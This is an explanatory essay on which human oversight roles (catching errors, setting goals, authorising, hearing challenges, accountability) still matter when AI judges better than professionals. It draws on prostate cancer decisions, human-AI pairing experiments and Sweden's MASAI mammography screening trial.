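# Which human roles in oversight are still needed when AI has better technical judgment

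## What overseers do, and what better technical judgment leaves open

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system's work and have the power to step in. Hospitals, government agencies and AI developers use it, and some laws require it. The usual argument for it is that people catch the system's mistakes. That argument gets weaker as AI systems match or beat professionals at technical judgment, meaning judgment on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a scan shows cancer or a proof is valid. If the system judges these questions better than the overseer does, it isn't obvious what the overseer is for.

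Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they succeed to the extent that harm becomes rarer or milder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. When an AI agent plans and acts across a long task, a person cannot approve every action, so only the two looser arrangements are possible.

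Where the person stands does not settle what the person contributes. For that it helps to take a single decision apart.

### One decision in four parts

A 62-year-old man diagnosed with cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate can have the gland removed, have radiotherapy, or put off both and have regular tests in case the cancer grows. His decision involves four questions: what will probably happen under each option, how good or bad each outcome would be, who may choose, and who is accountable for the choice afterwards.

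ProtecT, a large British trial, offers evidence on likely outcomes for men with prostate cancer, 1,643 of whom it randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a median of 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitoring group, 2.2% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the radiotherapy group, differences small enough to be chance. It had spread to other parts of the body in 9.4%, 4.7% and 5.0%, respectively. More than a third of the men had intermediate or high-risk disease, and the trial's first assessments didn't include the MRI scans that now guide diagnosis, so a man with low-risk cancer today can't assume these averages apply to him.

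The patient wants a forecast for himself, and AI now predicts better than conventional methods, though unevenly. In most of the studies that *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* reviews, AI models predicted outcomes better than the risk groups doctors normally use, which come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network in the US. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by outcome, models that read scans generally scored between 0.85 and 0.95, against roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for conventional methods. AI also graded biopsies about as well as pathologists did. But many of these comparisons test a model against a set of categories, which is easier to beat than a good doctor with the whole file. The grading tools also make mistakes. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* shows a tumour with patches of dead tissue,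 a sign of the most aggressive growth pattern. Two AI tools missed the patches and graded those areas one step too low. One tumour doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that AI's strength on one task in a specialty may not carry over to another.

AI's better judgment is easiest to establish in fields where later events show who was right, as years of follow-up do with cancer. No later event shows whether a soldier ought to fire at a man he may lawfully shoot, and nobody has shown that AI judges this better than people do.

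Suppose, though, that the forecast is excellent. The man still has to combine chances with values. The standard method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

To evaluate an action A, a decision-maker considers each possible outcome o. He multiplies P, the probability of o if he takes the action, by U, a number for how good o is, then adds up the results. A better predictor makes P more accurate but does not by itself supply U.

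The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She rates being dry but burdened with an umbrella at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected score of 5 and leaving it has an expected score of 4, so she should take it. If she instead rated those outcomes at 4, 2 and 8, taking it would score 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. The decision changes because the gaps between her ratings differ, although the forecast and her order of preference stay the same.

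The same thing happens with prostate cancer, where the stakes are higher. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* (Lane, Donovan and colleagues, 2022) followed ProtecT's patients for six years. By then 53% of the men on monitoring reported erectile dysfunction, against 85% after surgery and 74% after radiotherapy, and 20% of the surgical patients still needed pads for leaking urine. Compared with monitoring, surgery on average lowers the chance of the cancer spreading by 4.7 percentage points and raises the chance of erectile dysfunction by 32. A man who cares only about those two outcomes should choose surgery only if he considers spread more than about 6.8 times as bad as erectile dysfunction (32 divided by 4.7). He should have the operation if he considers it ten times as bad, but not if he considers it five times as bad.

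That sum is crude because it combines 15-year figures with 6-year ones and leaves out leakage, but it shows what a better predictor can do. If an AI model predicted from this man's scans that surgery would cut his own risk of spread by only 2 points, the threshold would rise from 6.8 to 16. He would then know the threshold much more accurately, but he would still have to work out whether he is above or below it. General health scores won't help him do that, since Lane and colleagues found that no treatment changed them.

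In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model decisions by separating prediction from "judgment", their term for working out payoffs, which they treat as an activity that takes effort. In one example, a bank must decide whether to approve a credit card payment. If it knows for certain whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know only that approving is better for honest payments and refusing is better for fraudulent ones. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Better prediction therefore reduces how much a decision-maker has to work out about values, and under certainty it is enough to rank the options. The model also assumes that only humans can supply the payoffs, which was reasonable in 2019 but is dated now that a chatbot can ask a patient what he dreads most and suggest the numbers. In another paper,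 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb raised the case of an AI that learns to predict people's judgments.

Having the best judgment does not by itself give someone the right to decide. In the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), for example, Lord Kerr and Lord Reed reasoned that an adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which of the available treatments to undergo, if any, and that doctors must have her consent before they interfere with her body. According to the summary from The National Archives (2015), the doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that she knows the material risks and the reasonable alternatives.

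Answerability is closely tied to that right. Dignity in Care's *New Rules of Consent* reprints a passage of the judgment explaining that a patient can in principle sue for negligence if a careful doctor would have disclosed the risk that injured her and she would have avoided the injury had she known.

### The jobs within oversight

An overseer may have a hand in any of these parts. The distinct jobs, or oversight functions, are these:

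- Catching errors is noticing that an output is wrong and putting it right, if need be by an override, in which a person replaces the AI's output with a different decision.
- Setting goals is deciding what the system should aim at and how much of one good it may give up for another. In the formula, this is the job of supplying U.
- Authorising is the act by which a person or body entitled to do so permits a goal, a rule or a single decision. The man with cancer does it when he consents to surgery.
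- Hearing challenges is taking objections from the people whom a decision affects, with the power to change it.
- Answering for results, or accountability, is a duty to explain the decision, accept sanctions for it and provide redress to anyone it harmed.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a regulator might want a human to fill, some of which have little to do with oversight. A "warm body" preserves a human job. A "friction" human slows the system down, which a timer could also do. A "stand-in" serves as proof that someone has acted on the risk, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. Their main complaint is that policymakers rarely state which role they have in mind, so nobody can tell whether the human is filling it.

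Catching errors is the role most people think of first, and it can matter a great deal. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of benefit fraud and begin taking money from their wages with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added, and a reviewer who lets through that many false accusations is hardly a safeguard. MIDAS was also a bad system, and a good one is the harder case. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the people whose imperfections the machine was meant to overcome then end up supervising it.

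Accountability can fail in a different way, when a person is blamed for a problem that a system helped cause. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The crew had passed steering control between stations without knowing it, because the notice on the screen was too small for the helmsmen to register. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody who developed or deployed the steering system faced any known consequences. Crootof and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers.

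Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. They argue that the first three together are enough to make someone morally responsible. The crew lacked enough knowledge of the situation. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adopts an existing division of accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. Under that division, a crumple zone provides sanctions but very little transparency or answerability.

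### Two kinds of reason for keeping a human

A reason for keeping a human in an oversight role is instrumental if the human makes the result better, and it no longer holds once a machine does the job better. A reason is constitutive if part of the job is that a human or a human institution does it. Consent is the clearest case, because if someone else agrees to an operation on behalf of a patient who is awake and able to answer, there has been no consent at all.

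Much of the writing on oversight gives instrumental reasons for it. Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by the harm it prevents, and Sterz and colleagues assume it should not be an end in itself. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues explicitly from accuracy that a person should treat an AI's output as one reason among others and keep exercising judgment, partly because the system may hide errors. This approach works as long as the person knows something the AI has not already taken into account and weighs it well. Experiments can test whether people do weigh it well.

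Some arguments mix the two kinds. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the claim that human dignity requires a human decision-maker. In the strong version, the human's presence is itself a form of respect. In the weak version, the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening to an objection, so a machine that could do the same might in principle take over. Arguments from public acceptance can also confuse the two. Crootof and colleagues cite a survey-based study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The study measured perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept a decision-maker as entitled to decide. This perception is a real reason to keep a human, but only until attitudes change. Normative legitimacy, which is whether the decision-maker is in fact entitled to decide, does not depend on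 opinion in the same way.

Political philosophers disagree about how much of authority is constitutive. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), David Estlund rejects the inference from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "therefore I should rule," asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only when a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. A machine's record at reading scans might meet that condition, but a claim to know better than citizens what is worth having almost certainly would not.

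Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, argues by contrast that expertise can ground legitimate authority. She defends the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. On that view, authority is a means to an end, and a sufficiently reliable machine could have some. But Peter thinks many political questions are too complex for robust expertise to exist, so people still have to answer to one another. Rost also reads Raz's account as applying only where people can still assess the authority's record for themselves.

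We can test each function by asking what people would lose if a more accurate machine took it over. They would lose nothing if it took over the man's forecast, provided someone can still tell that the machine is more accurate. That condition matters because, as Rost argues, several seemingly independent safeguards all rest on the same human ability to check, and weaken together when it goes. With consent, if a system predicted each patient's choice with 99% accuracy and booked operations accordingly, nearly all patients would get the treatment they would have picked, but they would have surgery without agreeing to it. Answering for results falls somewhere between these cases. An injured patient loses something if there is nobody to sue or demand an explanation from, but a hospital or manufacturer can fill that role without an employee approving each decision.

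### Three things that "context" can mean

Defenders of a human role often appeal to context, arguing that the person knows the particular case while the machine has the general rule. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available. The assumption fails if the clinic has no blood or if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Crootof and colleagues group the two situations together, but each calls for a different remedy, and "contextual judgment" also covers a third thing.

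The system was not given the fact that the blood bank was empty, and more data fully solves that problem. Once someone connects the system to the clinic's stock records, no human at the bedside has to remember whether blood is available.

The refusal reflects what the patient cares about. If his file already records this, it is just another missing fact. Preferences nobody has stated are harder to deal with. In *Montgomery* the court quoted Lord Scarman, who said that a patient may have "circumstances, objectives, and values" that lead him away from the purely medical answer, and that he may reasonably keep these from his doctor. Often nobody asks about them. In *Elicitation of preferences in the second half of the shared decision making*, an interview study, most patients recalled no discussion of their preferences and no prompting to work out what mattered to them. More data on other patients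 would improve a guess about this one, but it can't record a view he has not yet formed. The man with cancer may not know whether he sits above or below 6.8 until somebody puts the trade to him. The remedy is value elicitation, which means finding out what people want or think right in a form that can guide a decision, and a machine may well be able to do the asking.

The third thing is the authority to decide, which a system cannot get from data. Even if it has a complete and correct record of the case, including the fact that the patient is entitled to choose, the choice still belongs to the patient.

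Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, would dispute that data can solve even the first problem. They hold that a practised person sees what a situation calls for in a way that no one can write down as rules. In their main example, a military targeting system may correctly identify an enemy whom soldiers may lawfully attack but miss the reasons for holding fire. They argue that if the human ability could be codified, engineers could and probably would have built it in already. But a machine may still be able to learn a skill that nobody can write down, and Wood and Rebera themselves describe trained systems as forming patterns that no human put there. Their argument therefore shows at most that machines lack this sensitivity now, which is an instrumental reason for human oversight that may stop applying as machines improve.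 Their other reason, that humans can bear moral responsibility for the shot and machines cannot, does not depend on how well the system judges the situation.

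## Experiments that pair people with AI

Catching errors is the easiest oversight function to test. An experimenter can count the mistakes on a task when people do it alone, when an AI does it alone, and when people do it with the AI's help. If the pair does better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy, the person is adding accuracy. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, the person is reducing accuracy, at least on whatever the experimenter measured.

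Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that paired people with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched three research databases and kept only studies that reported how well the humans alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, with enough statistical detail to compare them. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several set-ups or used several measures of success.

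To put very different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A g of zero means no difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The pairs did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the AI usually helped the people, but using only the stronger partner would have given better scores on average. Doing that requires knowing in advance which partner is stronger.

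When the humans were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the set-ups, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. They cite a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55%, and the two together 69%.

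The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when people decided between fixed options (g = −0.27) and gained when they created something open-ended (g = 0.19), although the gain rests on 34 comparisons and could be chance. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives diagnosing patients and spotting deepfakes as examples of deciding, and summarising social media posts as an example of creating. A person who accepts or rejects an AI's output is deciding, so the average loss on decision tasks is the result that applies to oversight.

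### Whether newer AI changes the result

These results are dated, since the experiments ended in June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. The loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using an almost entirely new set of studies. Pairs again did better than people working alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is less secure because fewer than one comparison in ten also tested the AI alone. The loss shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers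 at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are likely to be scarce in the data.

Few studies in medicine compare doctors alone, AI alone and the two together. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the studies that also tested the model alone, the clinician and model together did not always beat it. Gains over unaided doctors can still be large. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again with suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-career doctors went from 42% right to 69%, and senior doctors from 59% to 83%. Some of that improvement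 may come from seeing the cases twice. A gain over unaided doctors is a reason to give doctors the AI, but it doesn't show whether they improve on what the AI would do alone.

In one large experiment, people did improve on the answers of an AI that outscored them. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann then ran a similar analysis on older data from 1,621 people, some of whom received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse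 than people without it.

Being able to question the AI seems to help, though the two datasets also differ in their tasks and participants. The models are also old. A person can raise accuracy by up to 29 percentage points when the AI is right 71% of the time, but by only one point at most when it is right 99% of the time.

### When an override helps

Simple arithmetic explains why a better AI makes the human's job harder. Take a task with two possible answers, such as normal and abnormal. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right, h the share of its errors that the human overrides, and f the share of its correct outputs that the human overrides. With only two answers, overriding an error always repairs it and overriding a correct output always creates a new error. The human therefore repairs h(1 − a) of all cases and spoils f × a of them, so overriding raises accuracy only if:

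h(1 − a) > f × a, or equivalently h/f > a/(1 − a)

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer overrides 40% of its errors and 5% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 of the AI's 50 errors but replaces about 47 of its 950 correct outputs with wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to just over 92%.

She is a decent reviewer. She is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and if the AI were right only 80% of the time, she would repair 80 cases in 1,000 and spoil 40. But once the AI's accuracy passes about 89%, she spoils more outputs than she repairs. To help a 95% accurate AI, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and at 99% more than 99 times. If she still caught 40% of the errors of a 99% accurate AI, she would repair four outputs in every 1,000, so she would have to spoil fewer than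 four of the 990 correct ones.

This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. In the example with 95% accuracy, the reviewer is worth having if the errors she repairs are on average more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of their first review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) similarly suggest that it may be worth including people who prevent rare, very harmful errors even if the AI is more accurate on average. Weighing one kind of error against the other is part of setting goals.

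*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. That puts h, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch, between 52% and 67%. Even at 67%, a reviewer of a 99% accurate AI would have to leave more than 99.3% of its correct outputs alone to improve on its accuracy.

Other results are worse. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the rate of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence shows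 it is wrong. Experience reduced the bias but didn't come close to removing it. Believing that the advice comes from a machine may be only part of the cause. In another experiment, humans wrote all the advice, and wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI.

Giving someone the power to override, as the European Union's AI law does for some systems, doesn't by itself improve either h or f.

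### A heart-sound AI that gets worse

An AI's accuracy can also drop while it is in use, for example because of a software fault or a change in the patient population. A human could then be a useful safeguard even if she made results slightly worse when the AI was working normally. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they call physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

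Each participant judged 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants the AI had scored 96% in earlier tests, but edited its advice to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also mismatched the sound and the picture on the screen, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

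On the first ten recordings the participants scored 81%, below the AI's 90%. By the override formula, they must have overridden about 10% of the AI's correct answers if nobody caught its one error, and about 21% if everybody did. On the last ten the AI was always wrong, so every override was right and the participants' score of 58% equals h. They accepted the AI's wrong answer in the other 42% of judgments.

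From the second set of recordings onwards, people using the AI scored higher than it did, so they made up for some of its decline. But they scored lower than people who judged the same sounds without the AI, so a hospital would have been better off not using this failing AI.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Researchers have proposed this technique, called cognitive forcing, to keep people thinking for themselves, but it didn't help here. On the last ten recordings, 52% of the final answers from participants who decided first were correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's advice straight away. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so some participants who decided first must have given up a correct answer after the AI disagreed. With 24 people in each group, I would be wary of concluding that deciding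 first does harm.

Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting after the experiment, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI. The AI's performance collapsed more quickly and severely than in most real failures, but participants had no patient in front of them and no medical history to check. A real failure might be easier to spot with that information, or harder if it were subtle and the doctor were tired. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to find such faults because they can track results across many patients. That is still oversight, but an institution does it with monitoring software, without needing anyone to catch the fault at the bedside.

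### How radiologists weigh advice

Participants in the heart-sound experiment both overrode correct advice and followed wrong advice. The economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how people come to do both in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the study used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

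On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its prediction with a radiologist's own estimate would have given 0.88. Seeing the prediction moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. It helped when the AI was confident that disease was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

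To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. In simplified form:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and count only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, so b was below 1. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

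Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI then reports a finding that is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by three and gets 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of disease. But the AI may be reacting to the same shadow. Among patients who have that shadow, its report might be only 1.2 times as common in the sick, and the right odds would be 3.6 to 1, or 78%. Double-counting evidence in this way can make the AI's help harmful. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, still leave radiologists better off with it than without it.

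The AI in this experiment dates from 2019 and was given only the X-ray, so a current system would probably score higher, but the radiologists' mistakes may persist. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on AI recommendations, also finds that people give them too little weight. In everyday use, doctors' habits differ and change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked how often radiologists disagreed with an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Among those who disagreed with it most, disagreement fell at first and later rose, possibly because they deferred too much early on and then returned to their own judgment.

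Telling people to trust AI more, or less, therefore has limited benefit. A reviewer who trusts it more will change fewer correct outputs into wrong ones, but she will also fix fewer errors. To improve at both, she has to get better at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### Why attention costs more as errors become rare

A reviewer who can spot errors still has to keep looking for them. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes work by its researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on motivating reviewers. As the AI improves, careful checking changes the outcome less often, so an employer has to pay more to make it worth the effort.

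*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any worker effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Suppose, for example, that checking a case takes effort a worker values at $1 and catches 40% of errors, and that her employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, checking changes the result in 2% of them, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the bonus must be at least $250. The employer would owe that bonus on almost every case, because almost every result is correct even without checking.

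Bastani and Cachon conclude that a sensible firm might hold back the AI, run it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Their argument assumes that workers weigh effort against pay, but many doctors would check the AI's work for other reasons. Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails, but this prediction needs testing on real clinicians. Employers could also pay for something other than accuracy, for instance by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and rewarding people for finding them.

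Workers' beliefs about the AI matter as well as their pay. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what the AI can do and so put their effort in the wrong place. In the model, this misplaced effort can keep a better AI from improving the team's performance.

Skill is a further cost. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns by working through the AI's failures and gets rusty when she leaves the work to it. To keep her skill from declining, she must stay fully engaged in at least this share of cases:

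minimum share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much she learns from a failure, and γ is how fast her skill fades. As failures become rarer, the minimum share approaches 100%. For radiology, the model gives a minimum of more than nine scans in ten, which would leave a very good AI with little to do. That number depends on the model's assumptions about learning, but a rising minimum is hard to avoid unless people learn as much from checking a correct output as from working out a failure.

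### Where a person can still add accuracy

People can still improve on a more accurate AI if they have information the AI lacks. In the X-ray experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answer. The AI did not have that history because privacy law and practical difficulties had kept such records out of its training. The radiologists will lose this advantage if the AI gets those records.

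People can also help if they can tell which cases the AI handles badly. In the earlier example of an AI that is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, suppose that 40 of its 50 errors fall among 100 cases of one recognisable type. If the same reviewer looks only at those 100, she corrects 16 errors and spoils three correct outputs. Accuracy rises to 96.3%, whereas it fell to about 92% when she reviewed everything. Her skill hasn't changed, but the AI is right in only 60% of the cases she now reviews. It is also easier for her to stay attentive, because errors are common in those cases.

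In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon distinguishes reviewing an AI's work and fixing it from a "third skill", knowing when to let the AI take a task. A person doesn't have to make that decision, though. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how best to assign X-ray cases using only the AI's predictions. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its advice, and few went to a radiologist who did. Their co-author Alex Moehring adds that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't already have, can sometimes be more useful because the radiologist has less information to double-count.

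There is less evidence from other fields, but it supports the same conclusion. In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Studies that divide the work may differ in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement. Their 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, which is too few to support a conclusion.

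People also need a chance to learn where the AI fails, and most experiments haven't given them one. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten. When participants got the AI's explanations but no such feedback, the pair did worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No study deliberately varied feedback, so the difference could have another cause.

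If Berger and colleagues are right, the pooled averages understate how well people perform when they work with the same AI for years and learn how their cases turned out. Many overseers never get that feedback. A radiologist reading chest X-rays often gets no definitive answer, so she can't easily learn which of her overrides were mistakes. Breast screening offers better feedback because later tests and cancers show what the readers missed. In Sweden, a large breast screening trial has used an AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

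## Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Two radiologists usually read each scan. They can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and decide together. Most European programmes use this double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) points out that double reading finds more cancers than single reading but roughly doubles the work. Nearly all of that work is spent on normal scans, because fewer than 1% of the women have cancer. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

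### One reader instead of two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether an AI could replace the second reader in most cases. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

1. An AI system called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
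2. One radiologist reads the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. They can see the score as they read.
3. On scans with scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marks suspicious areas. The marks stay hidden until the radiologist has read the scan and turns them on.
4. The radiologists clear the woman, recall her or send the case to a consensus meeting. If the scan is among the riskiest 1% or so, their instructions are to recall her unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

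The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score, hoping it would make them more alert on risky scans and slower to recall women with safe ones.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Sweden's ethics authority waived written consent, but women could opt out, and 172 did.

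*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. The screen missed some of these cancers. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

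| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Needless recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in needless recalls. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the final results as "fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the evidence. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for the effect of AI from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The trial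 aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate. It narrowly did so, as the data are compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, or never. Finding a cancer earlier can make treatment easier and more successful, but finding one that would never have caused harm only exposes the woman to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues provide some reassuring evidence that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, with no increase in the least aggressive type of pre-invasive growth.

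### What the remaining radiologist adds

MASAI shows that a screening programme that adds this AI can remove one of two human readers from about 92% of scans without losing accuracy. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show that the programme could remove the other reader as well. It also removed the second reader for most scans at the same time as it gave radiologists a risk score and marks on the image, so the results can't show how much each change mattered.

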